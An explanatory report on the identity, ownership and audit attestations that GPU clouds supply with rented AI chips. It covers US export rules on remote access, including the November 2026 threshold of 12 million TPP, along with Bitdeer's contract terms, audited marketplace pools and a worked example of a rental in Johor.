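# Compliance attestations sold with cloud GPU capacity, and what they verify

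## Renting AI chips and vouching for the customer

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the most powerful ones now train and run AI models in data centres. These chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so many companies rent them. A GPU cloud is a business that rents out remote access to AI chips, and the industry often calls newer firms that mainly do this "neoclouds". GPU clouds usually sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the cloud supplies computing, storage and networking, and the customer connects over the internet to run its own software.

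The US government restricts who may obtain advanced AI chips, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to some kinds of renting. GPU clouds increasingly supply evidence along with computing power, in the form of signed certificates, identity checks, audit reports, and cryptographic reports from the chips. Each contains or supports an attestation, a statement of fact that one party makes, on stated evidence, for another party to rely on. How reliable an attestation is depends heavily on what its maker could see, and there can be half a dozen companies between the chip factory and the person using the chips.

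### From the chip maker to the customer

Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, sells some of them directly and many through other firms. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels. Some end customers buy from Nvidia, and some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which mount the chips in complete machines. Others buy through distributors. A few large ones, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply smaller resellers around the world, which usually deal with the end customer.

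The chip maker knows less about where its chips are after the first sale. In its report for the quarter that ended on 26 July, Nvidia (2026) lists AI clouds among its indirect customers, which buy through other companies. It sorts revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be different. In that quarter, $27.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the fiscal year to January 2026 estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of the data-centre revenue from Taiwanese buyers. That estimate is precise enough for an investor but not much use to an official who wants to know which building a particular server is in.

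Some GPU clouds own their data centres, while others lease space and power from a landlord. The landlord knows its tenant, keeps a log of who enters, and meters the electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, treats power consumption as a rough proxy for computing activity, so a landlord can tell that the machines are busy but not who is using them. In *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig urges landlords that only host other people's servers to find out which GPUs are in the building, who owns them, who has access to them and for what purpose, which suggests that landlords don't always know.

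The GPU cloud provider sees more than anyone else in the chain except the customer. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, list the information available to it: the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, which it bills for, and how the chips are connected, which the customer specifies in the order. The provider does not ordinarily look at the customer's code or data. Some providers also sell confidential computing, a hardware protection that hides code and data from the provider while they run. This limits how far the provider can vouch for what a customer is doing, even though it is the company best placed to do so.

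A reseller or broker of computing time may also stand between the cloud and the user. In late November 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quoted the chief executive of Liquid Compute on Asian data centres that were trying to broker their capacity on the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, to US buyers. If a broker rents capacity and sublets it, the cloud's contract may name only the broker. Nvidia can also be a customer, because it has agreements under which AI clouds buy its equipment and it commits to buy cloud services back from them. The clouds may withdraw that capacity and sell it to others at a better price, which changes who uses the racks without changing their owner or location.

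### Why renting is a different problem from shipping

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and set out when a seller needs a licence. The rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, so a Malaysian company that resells a controlled GPU to a buyer in a neighbouring country is subject to them.

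BIS brought advanced computing chips under these controls in October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the long-run aim as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to get the computing power they need for frontier AI models, whether for military or civilian purposes. To write that aim into law, BIS has to define which chips and which companies the controls cover.

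The main measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each value). An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations, but each has half the bit length, so the TPP is the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting a chip's speed at a different precision. TPP can also be added across machines, so a hundred H100s have a combined TPP of about 1.6 million. The rules also use other measures, such as memory bandwidth, but TPP matters most for counting rented capacity.

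For companies, the starting point is Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, which here covers Hong Kong, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside the group. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement applies to chips for any entity that has its headquarters in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of corporate control, does. The requirement therefore covers a Shenzhen firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

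BIS designed most of these controls for goods that are shipped. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically, and BIS and the customs service can consult the filing (Avellar and Grunewald). Renting the same chip involves no shipment, only a login and an invoice. The chip stays in Malaysia, for example, while whoever holds the credentials uses its computing power. Heim and Egan pointed out in December 2023 that the controls then in force did not stop Chinese entities from using restricted chips in this way. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes Chinese firms as the dominant customers for rented computing power in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) announced its remote-access rule in November because, it said, remote arrangements through data centres in third countries could get round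 the existing restrictions. The rule's threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

Renting out a chip can give a company more control over its use than selling it, as Heim and Egan argued. A seller loses all influence over the chip at the point of sale, whereas a cloud company can check its customer's identity repeatedly, meter usage and cut off service at any time. They wanted the government to use that advantage rather than ban rentals. But the advantage exists only if the cloud company does the checks, and it earns money from the customer it is checking. Everyone else in the chain, including BIS, has to rely on what that company tells them.

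### Taking an attestation apart

Any attestation is easier to judge once the reader knows who makes the claim, what the claim is, what evidence supports it, what date it applies to, and who relies on it.

Greenberg Traurig recommends that data-centre landlords have customers certify that they will not use the services to develop advanced AI models, or AI for the military or surveillance sectors. The certificate concerns the customer's future conduct, and the only evidence for it is the customer's word, unless the landlord also obtains and uses the audit rights that the firm recommends. Because the certificate reflects the customer's position on the day it is signed, the firm also advises renewing it periodically. The landlord is not the only party that relies on it, since investors, lenders and major tenants increasingly expect to see documented compliance.

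Governments rely on attestations as well. A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 sets conditions on licences for certain chip exports to China. One condition is that the final recipient of the chips will run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who its customers are, who owns them and what they want the service for, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS then depends on the recipient to vet customers that BIS has not examined itself.

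The cloud provider's certificate is a declaration, whereas verification means that someone has checked the claim. Avellar and Grunewald define verification more strictly: the information gathered has to show, with little room for doubt, whether someone has broken export controls. Yet one of the procedures they propose shows how easily a reader can mistake a declaration for verification. The customer declares its line of business and the work it intends to run. An auditor compares the declaration with sources such as company registers and annual reports, then signs a form confirming that the declared use fits the business.

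At that point, the auditor has verified only that the customer is the kind of company that might plausibly do such work. Nobody has looked at what the GPUs did, so the form's account of the actual use is still an unverified declaration with a second signature. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low because a capable adversary could set up or buy a front company whose business would justify the order.

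A guarantee differs in that someone pays if the statement turns out to be false. Nvidia, for example, has promised to cover the data-centre lease obligations of certain AI clouds if they default, up to a total of $3.5 billion. A landlord with that promise can worry less about the cloud's accounts, because Nvidia has agreed to cover the rent if the cloud doesn't pay.

In export control the equivalent is the indemnity clause, in which a tenant warrants that it will obey US law and agrees to cover the landlord's losses if it does not. This transfers much less of the risk. The indemnity is worth no more than the tenant can pay, and BIS is not a party to the lease and so is not bound by it. Greenberg Traurig notes that most US export controls also carry strict liability, so a company can violate them without knowing or intending it. Nor can a payment reverse the harm if the wrong customer has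 trained a model on the chips. The tenant's willingness to put money behind its word does give the relying party some evidence that it will comply, but a tenant that expects to vanish risks little by signing.

### The five facts a relying party may want

People in the trade ask whether a customer or a cluster is "compliant", as if that were one property. Avellar and Grunewald divide the matter into location, user and use. For rented GPUs it helps to divide it a little further, into five facts:

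1. Who the customer is: the legal person that signs the contract, with a name, a registration number and an address.
2. Who controls it: the ultimate parent, if there is one, and the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company (rules often draw the line at a 25% stake or substantial control).
3. Where the chips are.
4. What state the chips are in: whether they are genuine, and whether they run the firmware, or built-in control software, that they should. Hardware attestation, a cryptographically signed report from the chip, addresses this one.
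5. What the customer uses them for.

Evidence for one claim in an attestation often does not support another. A company with a genuine Singapore registration may have a parent company in Shenzhen, and proof that a chip is in Johor does not show who logs in to it. The parties that rely on attestations also need different things. An AI developer protecting a secret model may care most about the state of the chips, while a lender may want to know that the chips securing its loan are still in the building.

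The facts also go out of date at different speeds. A working GPU cluster is inconvenient to move and usually stays where it is. Control of a company can change in a day through a sale of shares. The use can change within an hour, which adds to the difficulty of verifying a customer's stated purpose, something Heim and Egan already considered difficult in practice.

### An imaginary rental in Johor

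Suppose a startup in Singapore wants to train a speech-recognition model for the languages of Southeast Asia. On 1 December 2026 it rents 1,000 H100s for six months. They sit in 125 servers in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. The GPU cloud that owns the servers bought them from a reseller in 2025, before the November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for many chip shipments to Malaysia. It leases the data hall from a Malaysian landlord. A broker introduced the startup to the GPU cloud, but the startup signed its contract directly with the cloud. The founders own 40% of the startup, and a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the other 60%.

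| Fact | What the parties have stated | Who is in a position to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who the customer is | A private company on the Singapore register | The cloud, if it consults the register |
| Who controls it | A holding company with 60% | The founders, perhaps, and whoever is behind the holding company |
| Where the chips are | One hall in Johor | The landlord and the cloud |
| What state they are in | Genuine H100s with current firmware | The cloud, and the startup if it can obtain signed reports from the chips |
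| What they are used for | Training a speech model | The startup; the cloud sees chip-hours and the type of cluster |

A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the 12 million in the remote-access rule. That threshold counts only computing power for companies tied to D:5 or Macau, so it does not matter when the holding company belongs to an Indonesian conglomerate. The same arrangement may need a US licence if the owner is a company headquartered in Shanghai. The servers, invoices and electricity bill would look the same under either owner.

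The landlord also has reason to be careful. In November 2026, Malaysia advised data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed of Singapore, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The landlord in Johor can quickly check its tenant against those seven names, but its tenant is the cloud provider. Unless the landlord asks for more information than its lease normally provides, it won't know about the startup or the holding company.

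## What GPU clouds offer as compliance, and to whom

Vendors use "compliance" for both the evidence a customer may have to supply about itself and the evidence it may receive about the cloud. The cloud, its lenders and the US government rely on the evidence about the customer, who in turn relies on the evidence about the cloud. The startup in the Johor example might have to tell the GPU cloud who owns it, and might ask in return for an auditor's report on how the cloud protects customers' data.

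### What comes with the capacity

Cloud providers collect much of their evidence about customers at sign-up. Exoscale (2025), a European provider, has customers accept an end-use certificate by clicking a button. Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC* is an online questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes, and the company reviews the answers before clearing the customer to buy. Some providers also use IP addresses to block traffic from certain countries.

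Evidence about the cloud usually comes from an audit, most often in the form of a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor examines a company's security controls. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Spheron's *SOC 2 Compliant GPU Cloud Providers 2026*, a comparison by a competing cloud company, lists SOC 2 reports for CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Crusoe and several others, so having one no longer distinguishes a neocloud from its competitors. Customers often have to ask for the report itself. Runpod, which rents out GPUs in its partners' data centres, releases its SOC 2 report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Runpod also lets customers filter GPUs by compliance policy, so a hospital can view only machines eligible for work under HIPAA, the US law on health data.

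The largest clouds offer more specialised products. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out GPU machines with confidential computing, which lets a customer check a signed report from the chip before sending it any data. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft run separate regions for US government work and restrict who may use and operate them. Nvidia can also supply evidence, for example through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for companies that operate GPUs.

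### Audited pools on GPU marketplaces

A GPU marketplace lists machines that belong to many different owners, known as hosts. Some hosts are professional data-centre companies and others are much smaller, so marketplaces set apart a pool of machines in audited buildings. Vast.ai calls its pool "Secure Cloud" and explains the entry rules in *Datacenter Status*. The host must be a registered business with at least five GPU servers, and Vast.ai must be able to verify who owns it. The owner provides a passport or other government ID, and the company signs a hosting agreement. The data centre needs a current ISO 27001 certificate, and the host has to produce a contract or invoice that links its business to the building. (Spheron describes the certificate as encouraged but not required, which conflicts with Vast.ai's own rules.)

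Vast.ai also compiles documents on each host's ownership structure and source of funds, according to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. This is a fairly thorough KYC check on hosts, but the entry rules do not cover the people who rent the machines, so a host could pass every test and still serve a customer whose owner nobody has looked into.

The customer doesn't learn much about the host either. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Vast.ai*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, call the certified data centres "a notable step up" but would like to know more about the underlying providers, since customers generally see only a location. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* makes a similar complaint about Runpod, which shows customers a region and a choice of "secure" or "community". Several customers told the reviewers that getting a good machine felt like spinning a roulette wheel. In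 both cases customers have to trust the marketplace's check, because they can't repeat it without knowing the host's name.

### What costs extra

Audited pools are the clearest case of a higher price. In July 2026 Runpod charged $2.89 an hour for the PCIe version of the H100 on Secure Cloud, its audited pool, and from $1.99 on Community Cloud. For the SXM version, which has faster connections between chips, the prices were $4.39 and $2.69. Customers were probably paying for more than compliance, because the difference was 90 cents an hour for the PCIe version and $1.70 for the SXM version, even though the label and the audits were the same for both. Supply, demand and the reliability of the hosts may explain much of the difference. By December, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed only Secure Cloud prices. Vast.ai tells prospective hosts that users will typically pay more for equipment in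 a proper facility, but doesn't say how much.

Runpod signs custom agreements, including the contract that HIPAA requires for handling health data, only with customers that commit to spending at least $3,000 a month. Running one H100 PCIe on Secure Cloud all month costs about $2,100, so even a small business can reach the threshold. Customers that commit to less get the standard terms and can use the compliance filter.

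Certificates and KYC checks are conditions of access. Neither Exoscale's certificate nor Edgevana's questionnaire mentions a fee, and there is no evidence of a separate price for IP blocking. A hospital may pay more for a secure data centre, but few customers would pay extra for a provider to investigate them. The provider therefore has to recover the cost of those checks through its general prices or accept a lower margin.

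| Component | Who signs | Who checks | Who relies on it | Extra cost | Renewal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click-through certificate | The customer | The cloud, if it uses its audit rights | The cloud | None listed; condition of entry | Exoscale may ask again when its terms change |
| Onboarding questionnaire | The customer's authorised signer | The cloud | The cloud, and indirectly its lenders and BIS | None listed; condition of entry | When the cloud asks |
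| IP blocking | Nobody | The cloud's network | The cloud | No evidence of a separate price | At each connection |
| Audited pool | The host and the data centre's certifier | The marketplace and the certifier | The customer | Usually a higher hourly rate | When the data centre's certificate expires |
| Confidential GPU machine | The chip, cryptographically | The customer's software | The customer | Depends on the cloud and machine type | Whenever the customer requests a new report |
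| Government region | The cloud | The cloud and outside assessors | Public agencies and their contractors | Depends on the region | Depends on the government's programme |
| SOC 2 report | An outside auditor | The same auditor | Corporate buyers | No fee listed | Typically every 12 months |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | The same body | Corporate buyers | No fee listed | Every three years at Runpod |
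| Custom legal agreement | The cloud and the customer | Each side's lawyers | Mainly the customer | A commitment of $3,000 a month at Runpod | As the contract provides |

Vast.ai's first SOC 2 audit covered three months, and the company then adopted a 12-month cycle, according to *Vast.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification*.

### Bitdeer's measures of December 2026

Bitdeer AI Cloud is a Singapore-based neocloud whose parent company spun out of Bitmain, a large Chinese cryptocurrency mining company. *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (EconoTimes) describes two measures Bitdeer announced in early December 2026. Bitdeer restricted IP-based access to its GPU and Token services from countries and territories in Group D:5, citing compliance with US export controls, and it strengthened KYC reviews for all customers. In describing the policy, Bitdeer did not name the countries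 or set a timetable for reviewing the restrictions, and EconoTimes does not report what the stronger KYC reviews involve.

The IP block is easy to announce and apply, but an IP address shows at best roughly where a connection comes from, and what matters is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Shanghai company secretly owned the startup in the Johor example, the startup's engineers would still log in from Singapore and the block would not affect them. It would, however, stop an American customer's employee logging in from a hotel in Beijing. A user in China could also route the connection through another country. The block will mostly catch people who are not trying to hide, though some of them may be customers Bitdeer is not allowed to serve.

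The KYC reviews could matter much more, because they could add a good deal to the checks Bitdeer describes. Its May guide, *Entity Verification* (2026), requires a company to submit its country of registration, name, registration number, addresses and a business document. The details must match the document exactly, which makes the identity check strict, but the listed steps don't require the company to disclose who owns or controls it, or what it wants the GPUs for.

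Even so, Bitdeer had a reputation for being hard to get into. *Bitdeer*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that an "aggressive KYC process" kept them from renting a GPU during their first round of tests. They got access to the company's Malaysian site only later, for an April 2026 update. Bitdeer may ask some customers for more than the guide lists, but turning applicants away is weak evidence that a cloud asks the right questions.

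### Who carries the risk under the contract

The contract lets a cloud demand more information and act on it. Bitdeer's standard agreement for GPU services, in a copy from June 2026, requires customers to supply any necessary KYC information on request and keep it accurate. They must provide a list of users within five business days of an order and report changes within two. They may not resell or share the service without written consent, which matters because a KYC check is of little use if the customer can sublet the machines to someone else.

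The customer also warrants, or promises in the contract, that neither it nor its users are under sanctions from the US Treasury or State Department, the United Nations, the European Union, Britain or Singapore. The list omits the US Commerce Department, which maintains the Entity List of companies that face special export restrictions. A customer on the Entity List would breach its warranties only if it broke a broader promise that the transaction violates no export-control law.

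A more specific clause on China forbids customers to use the service to provide computing to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or to train models for them, where the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The wording closely follows a policy statement from BIS (2025) on access to chips for training AI models. The clause does not ban Chinese customers outright. A company in Hangzhou that trained a shopping assistant for its own use would not obviously breach it, even if the rental was large enough to need a licence under the rule of November 2026. Bitdeer would again have to rely on the general promise to obey export law.

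If Bitdeer suspects a breach, the agreement allows but does not require it to audit the customer's use of the service, for instance with software tools. Bitdeer may suspend a customer that violates any term, and the customer has to keep paying during the suspension. It may also end the contract immediately if control of the customer changes, but the agreement does not define a change of control. The customer has a general duty to keep its information accurate but no express duty to report such a change, so Bitdeer might not find out if the startup's holding company in the British Virgin Islands were sold.

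Most of the financial risk falls on the customer. It must indemnify Bitdeer in full for losses from any breach, including penalties and legal costs, while Bitdeer's liability is generally limited to the last three months of fees. Bitdeer is also not liable if a government denies or cancels an export licence and the service stops. If the stoppage lasts more than 30 days, the customer can leave, but the clause does not excuse it from paying in the meantime. Exoscale's certificate has similar terms on resale, audits, suspension and indemnity.

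Only Bitdeer can enforce these promises. Under the confidentiality clause, Bitdeer may disclose a customer's confidential information only to its own staff, agents and subcontractors, or where a law, a court or a stock exchange requires it. On a plain reading, a lender would need the customer's consent to see its KYC file. Bitdeer makes no warranty about its services, so a customer that wants assurance about the cloud has to rely on the audit reports.

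### Why clouds offer it

Access to chips may now be the strongest motive for a cloud in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes some transactions with US-headquartered companies. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* reports that Bitdeer had 4,328 GPUs in place at the end of September and a backlog of $2.9 billion in cloud orders, about 34 times its annualised revenue from current GPU orders. With that backlog and a data centre under development in Johor, Bitdeer has good reason to show BIS that it screens its customers.

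US export policy offers precedents for making such screening a condition of supply. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 and later abandoned, would have tied larger amounts of computing power to stricter security and KYC requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the government has since applied many of the same requirements case by case, including in its authorisation for certain Middle Eastern countries.

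Lenders also apply pressure. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in November Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added terms on US chip rules to a possible loan of up to $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres. A breach could allow the banks to declare a default. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said at the time that their firms had not changed their terms. By early December, however, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank were among the lenders asking Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, whether it could legally receive the chips and rent out their computing power. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that Zankore had not yet drawn on its loan facility of up to $3.1 billion. A KYC team costs little compared with loans of this size.

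Corporate buyers want something different, which is evidence that lets them approve a vendor. Runpod advertises "Security your reviewers can sign off on" and says that customers in regulated industries often can't approve a vendor without a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers a period of months. A report therefore helps a provider sell to these customers, whether or not it improves security. Legal protection matters too. Greenberg Traurig presents its advice to landlords as a way to reduce regulatory and reputational risk. With a signed certificate, a landlord has a record that it asked and can pursue the signer if the answer was false.

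Selling compliance with capacity can spread good practice. A startup renting eight GPUs can't send an auditor to the data centre, but it can choose a cloud that has already paid for an audit. On Vast.ai, hosts in the audited pool get a blue label and generally rank higher in searches, which gives even small hosts a reason to move their servers into a certified building and prove who owns the servers.

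A security audit can also reassure people about matters it does not cover, such as whether a cloud may serve its main customer. Bitdeer's home page displays SOC 2 and ISO 27001 logos beside its GPU offers, and a visitor could easily take them to mean that the company is compliant in general. Spheron lists both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for GMI Cloud, another neocloud. In its case, The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that a private credit fund backed away from a $300 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Thai data centre that was expected to serve the Chinese company Tencent.

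Bundling attestations with GPU capacity probably does more for security than for export compliance. Customers want secure machines and will pay for them, so clouds compete to provide evidence of security. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks mainly benefit other parties, and a cloud that asks awkward questions may lose business to one that doesn't. Lenders can change this incentive by withholding funds. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that data-centre operators may ask customers to identify who will use the capacity and to report changes in ownership or use. Bitdeer's June contract already required a list of users, but it did not expressly require notice of a new owner.

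## What US export rules ask of a GPU cloud

For years, companies that rented out computing power could largely ignore US export law. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written interpretation of its own regulations, concluding that the EAR did not cover computing capacity provided through a grid or a cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley (2026) links the opinion to what BIS counted as an export. Exports included shipping hardware abroad, sending software code abroad and offering code for download there. They did not include letting a foreigner run software on an American server, provided that the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

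On that view, a customer in Shanghai who rents a GPU in Johor receives only the results of calculations. The seller might have needed a licence to ship the chip to Malaysia, but BIS then had little authority over who used it remotely. This limit mattered much more once BIS began to restrict advanced AI chips in October 2022.

### Narrowing the gap, 2025 and 2026

On 13 May 2025 BIS published the policy statement that Bitdeer's contract clause on China closely follows. BIS called it an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It listed three activities that might need a licence when they help to train AI models for companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau:

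- supplying advanced chips to a cloud that will use them for such training;
- switching chips that a cloud already has to such training;
- any support, contract work or employment by a "US person" that may assist such training.

A licence might be necessary only if the party had knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within a foreign country, so a GPU can be "transferred" without leaving its rack if its owner gives it a new use or a new customer. This definition let BIS include chips that a cloud already had, and regulate some rentals without withdrawing its opinion that renting is not an export.

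The knowledge condition kept the policy narrow. A chatbot developer in Hangzhou is unlikely to tell its cloud provider that an intelligence agency will use the model, and may not know this itself. BIS also threatened a penalty that required less proof. It could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule.

The January 2026 rule was about selling chips to China, but its licence conditions also affected clouds. BIS would now consider some exports from the United States to China case by case, provided the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). An H100 is under the first limit. The same chips faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS expects to refuse the licence, if they were going to China from a third country or to a data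 centre outside China whose owner had its headquarters or parent company in China.

*Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a summary of the January rule, describes what an exporter had to provide. A US-headquartered laboratory with no financial stake in the deal had to test the chips in the United States and confirm their technical capabilities. If the recipient planned to rent out the chips, the exporter had to give BIS a list of intended remote users who were located, or had an ultimate parent, in China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The exporter also had to verify the recipient's KYC checks, physical security, and limits on remote access and transfers of model weights. An exporter can get most of this information only from the recipient.

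The 31 May 2026 guidance on headquarters still left a gap. A Shenzhen firm's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to obtain the chips but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian cloud provider. BIS closed much of that gap in November.

### The remote-access rule

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The licensing officers who have to apply the rule may therefore be learning its details at the same time as everyone else.

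The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where other documents use AI, and a footnote attributes the term to an executive order. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. The document is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, while BIS collects comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

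Its central provision is section 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips if it knows they will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case.

BIS sorts controlled goods by code, and Morrison Foerster lists the codes that the section covers. They include advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold by itself. They also include servers that contain such a chip but that BIS would normally classify under another heading. The EAR usually exempts foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but that exemption does not apply here, so a server assembled in Taiwan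 around American chips is covered.

The seller needs a licence if it knows of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to ask. But a reseller that sold GPUs to an apparently ordinary Malaysian cloud in 2025 does not break section 744.24 just because the cloud finds a Chinese customer in 2027.

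TPP measures speed, so the threshold of about 760 H100s appears to depend on the size of a rental, not its length. Renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend would exceed it, but renting 700 for three years would not.

Capacity in different buildings can count together toward the limit if the data centres are linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a cloud rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but if the two work as one system, their total of about 15.8 million is over it.

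How to count several customers is less clear. Wiley describes computing power provided to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each might both be under the threshold on Wiley's wording, while the data centre might be over it on Morrison Foerster's. A careful cloud provider would add the two together. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding capacity, and that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the capacity serving these customers from the rest.

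A Chinese AI developer could also avoid the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected clouds. None would exceed the limit, or ordinarily know about the other four. Splitting a cluster this way makes it much worse for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but matters less for running a finished model for many users. The May 2025 policy has no such threshold, so a cloud that knows it is helping to train a model for military intelligence may need a licence for a much smaller rental.

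The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on where the customer is registered or where its engineers work. A Chinese investor with a 20% stake would not normally make a startup's ultimate parent Chinese, but under the rule's summary, data centres should look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 or Macau. The cloud provider therefore has to ask about more owners than the licence test covers. This is sensible, because it can't identify the ultimate parent without following the chain of ownership.

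BIS again relies on its broad definition of a transfer, which covers later changes of use. If a data centre later starts to provide these companies with computing power above the threshold, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence, even if whoever now has the chips took no part in the original sale. This is probably the most important part of the rule for an established GPU cloud, because signing a new customer may require a licence.

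**Recommender systems.** BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because in its view they do not pose the same threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the computing power must be used only for such systems, and the parties must meet reporting requirements. A Chinese social media company could rent a very large cluster to rank videos under this exemption. If it also used the cluster to train a language model, the exemption would no longer apply, but the cloud provider's bill might look much the same.

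Section 744.24 and the January rule together restrict renting chips less than owning them. A Chinese company that wants its own chips in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. If it rents from a Malaysian cloud instead, the cloud doesn't need a licence under this section below 12 million TPP, and above that it can apply for case-by-case review. This gives Chinese firms a reason to rent, so clouds have a reason to track exactly how much each one is renting.

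### Five countries and the exception for American companies

A separate part of the rule introduces a licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or transferred within them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies whoever the cloud's customers are, so a supplier still needs a licence for the next delivery to a Malaysian cloud that serves only Malaysian hospitals.

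The main exception is for companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the exporter reports the transaction as the rule requires. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Johor more easily than a local competitor can. The exception does not extend to section 744.24, so if the American provider rents 1,000 H100s to a company from Shanghai, it still needs a licence for that use.

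The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and tighter export controls among the possible consequences. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. Singapore was also looking for ways to give legitimate businesses trusted access to advanced chips. Malaysia pointed to permits it introduced in July 2025 for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. Those permits cover the movement of chips, so they don't apply to a foreign customer who logs in to a server that stays in Malaysia.

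### The Johor rental under the rule

Suppose the holding company in the British Virgin Islands belongs to a company headquartered in Shanghai. The startup's ultimate parent is then in D:5, and the 1,000 H100s it rents are above the threshold. The startup is training a speech-recognition model, not a recommender system. The rental began on 1 December, after the rule took effect, so the GPU cloud can't use the transition period for existing services. If the GPU cloud had knowledge of who the parent was, it should have obtained a licence before giving the startup access.

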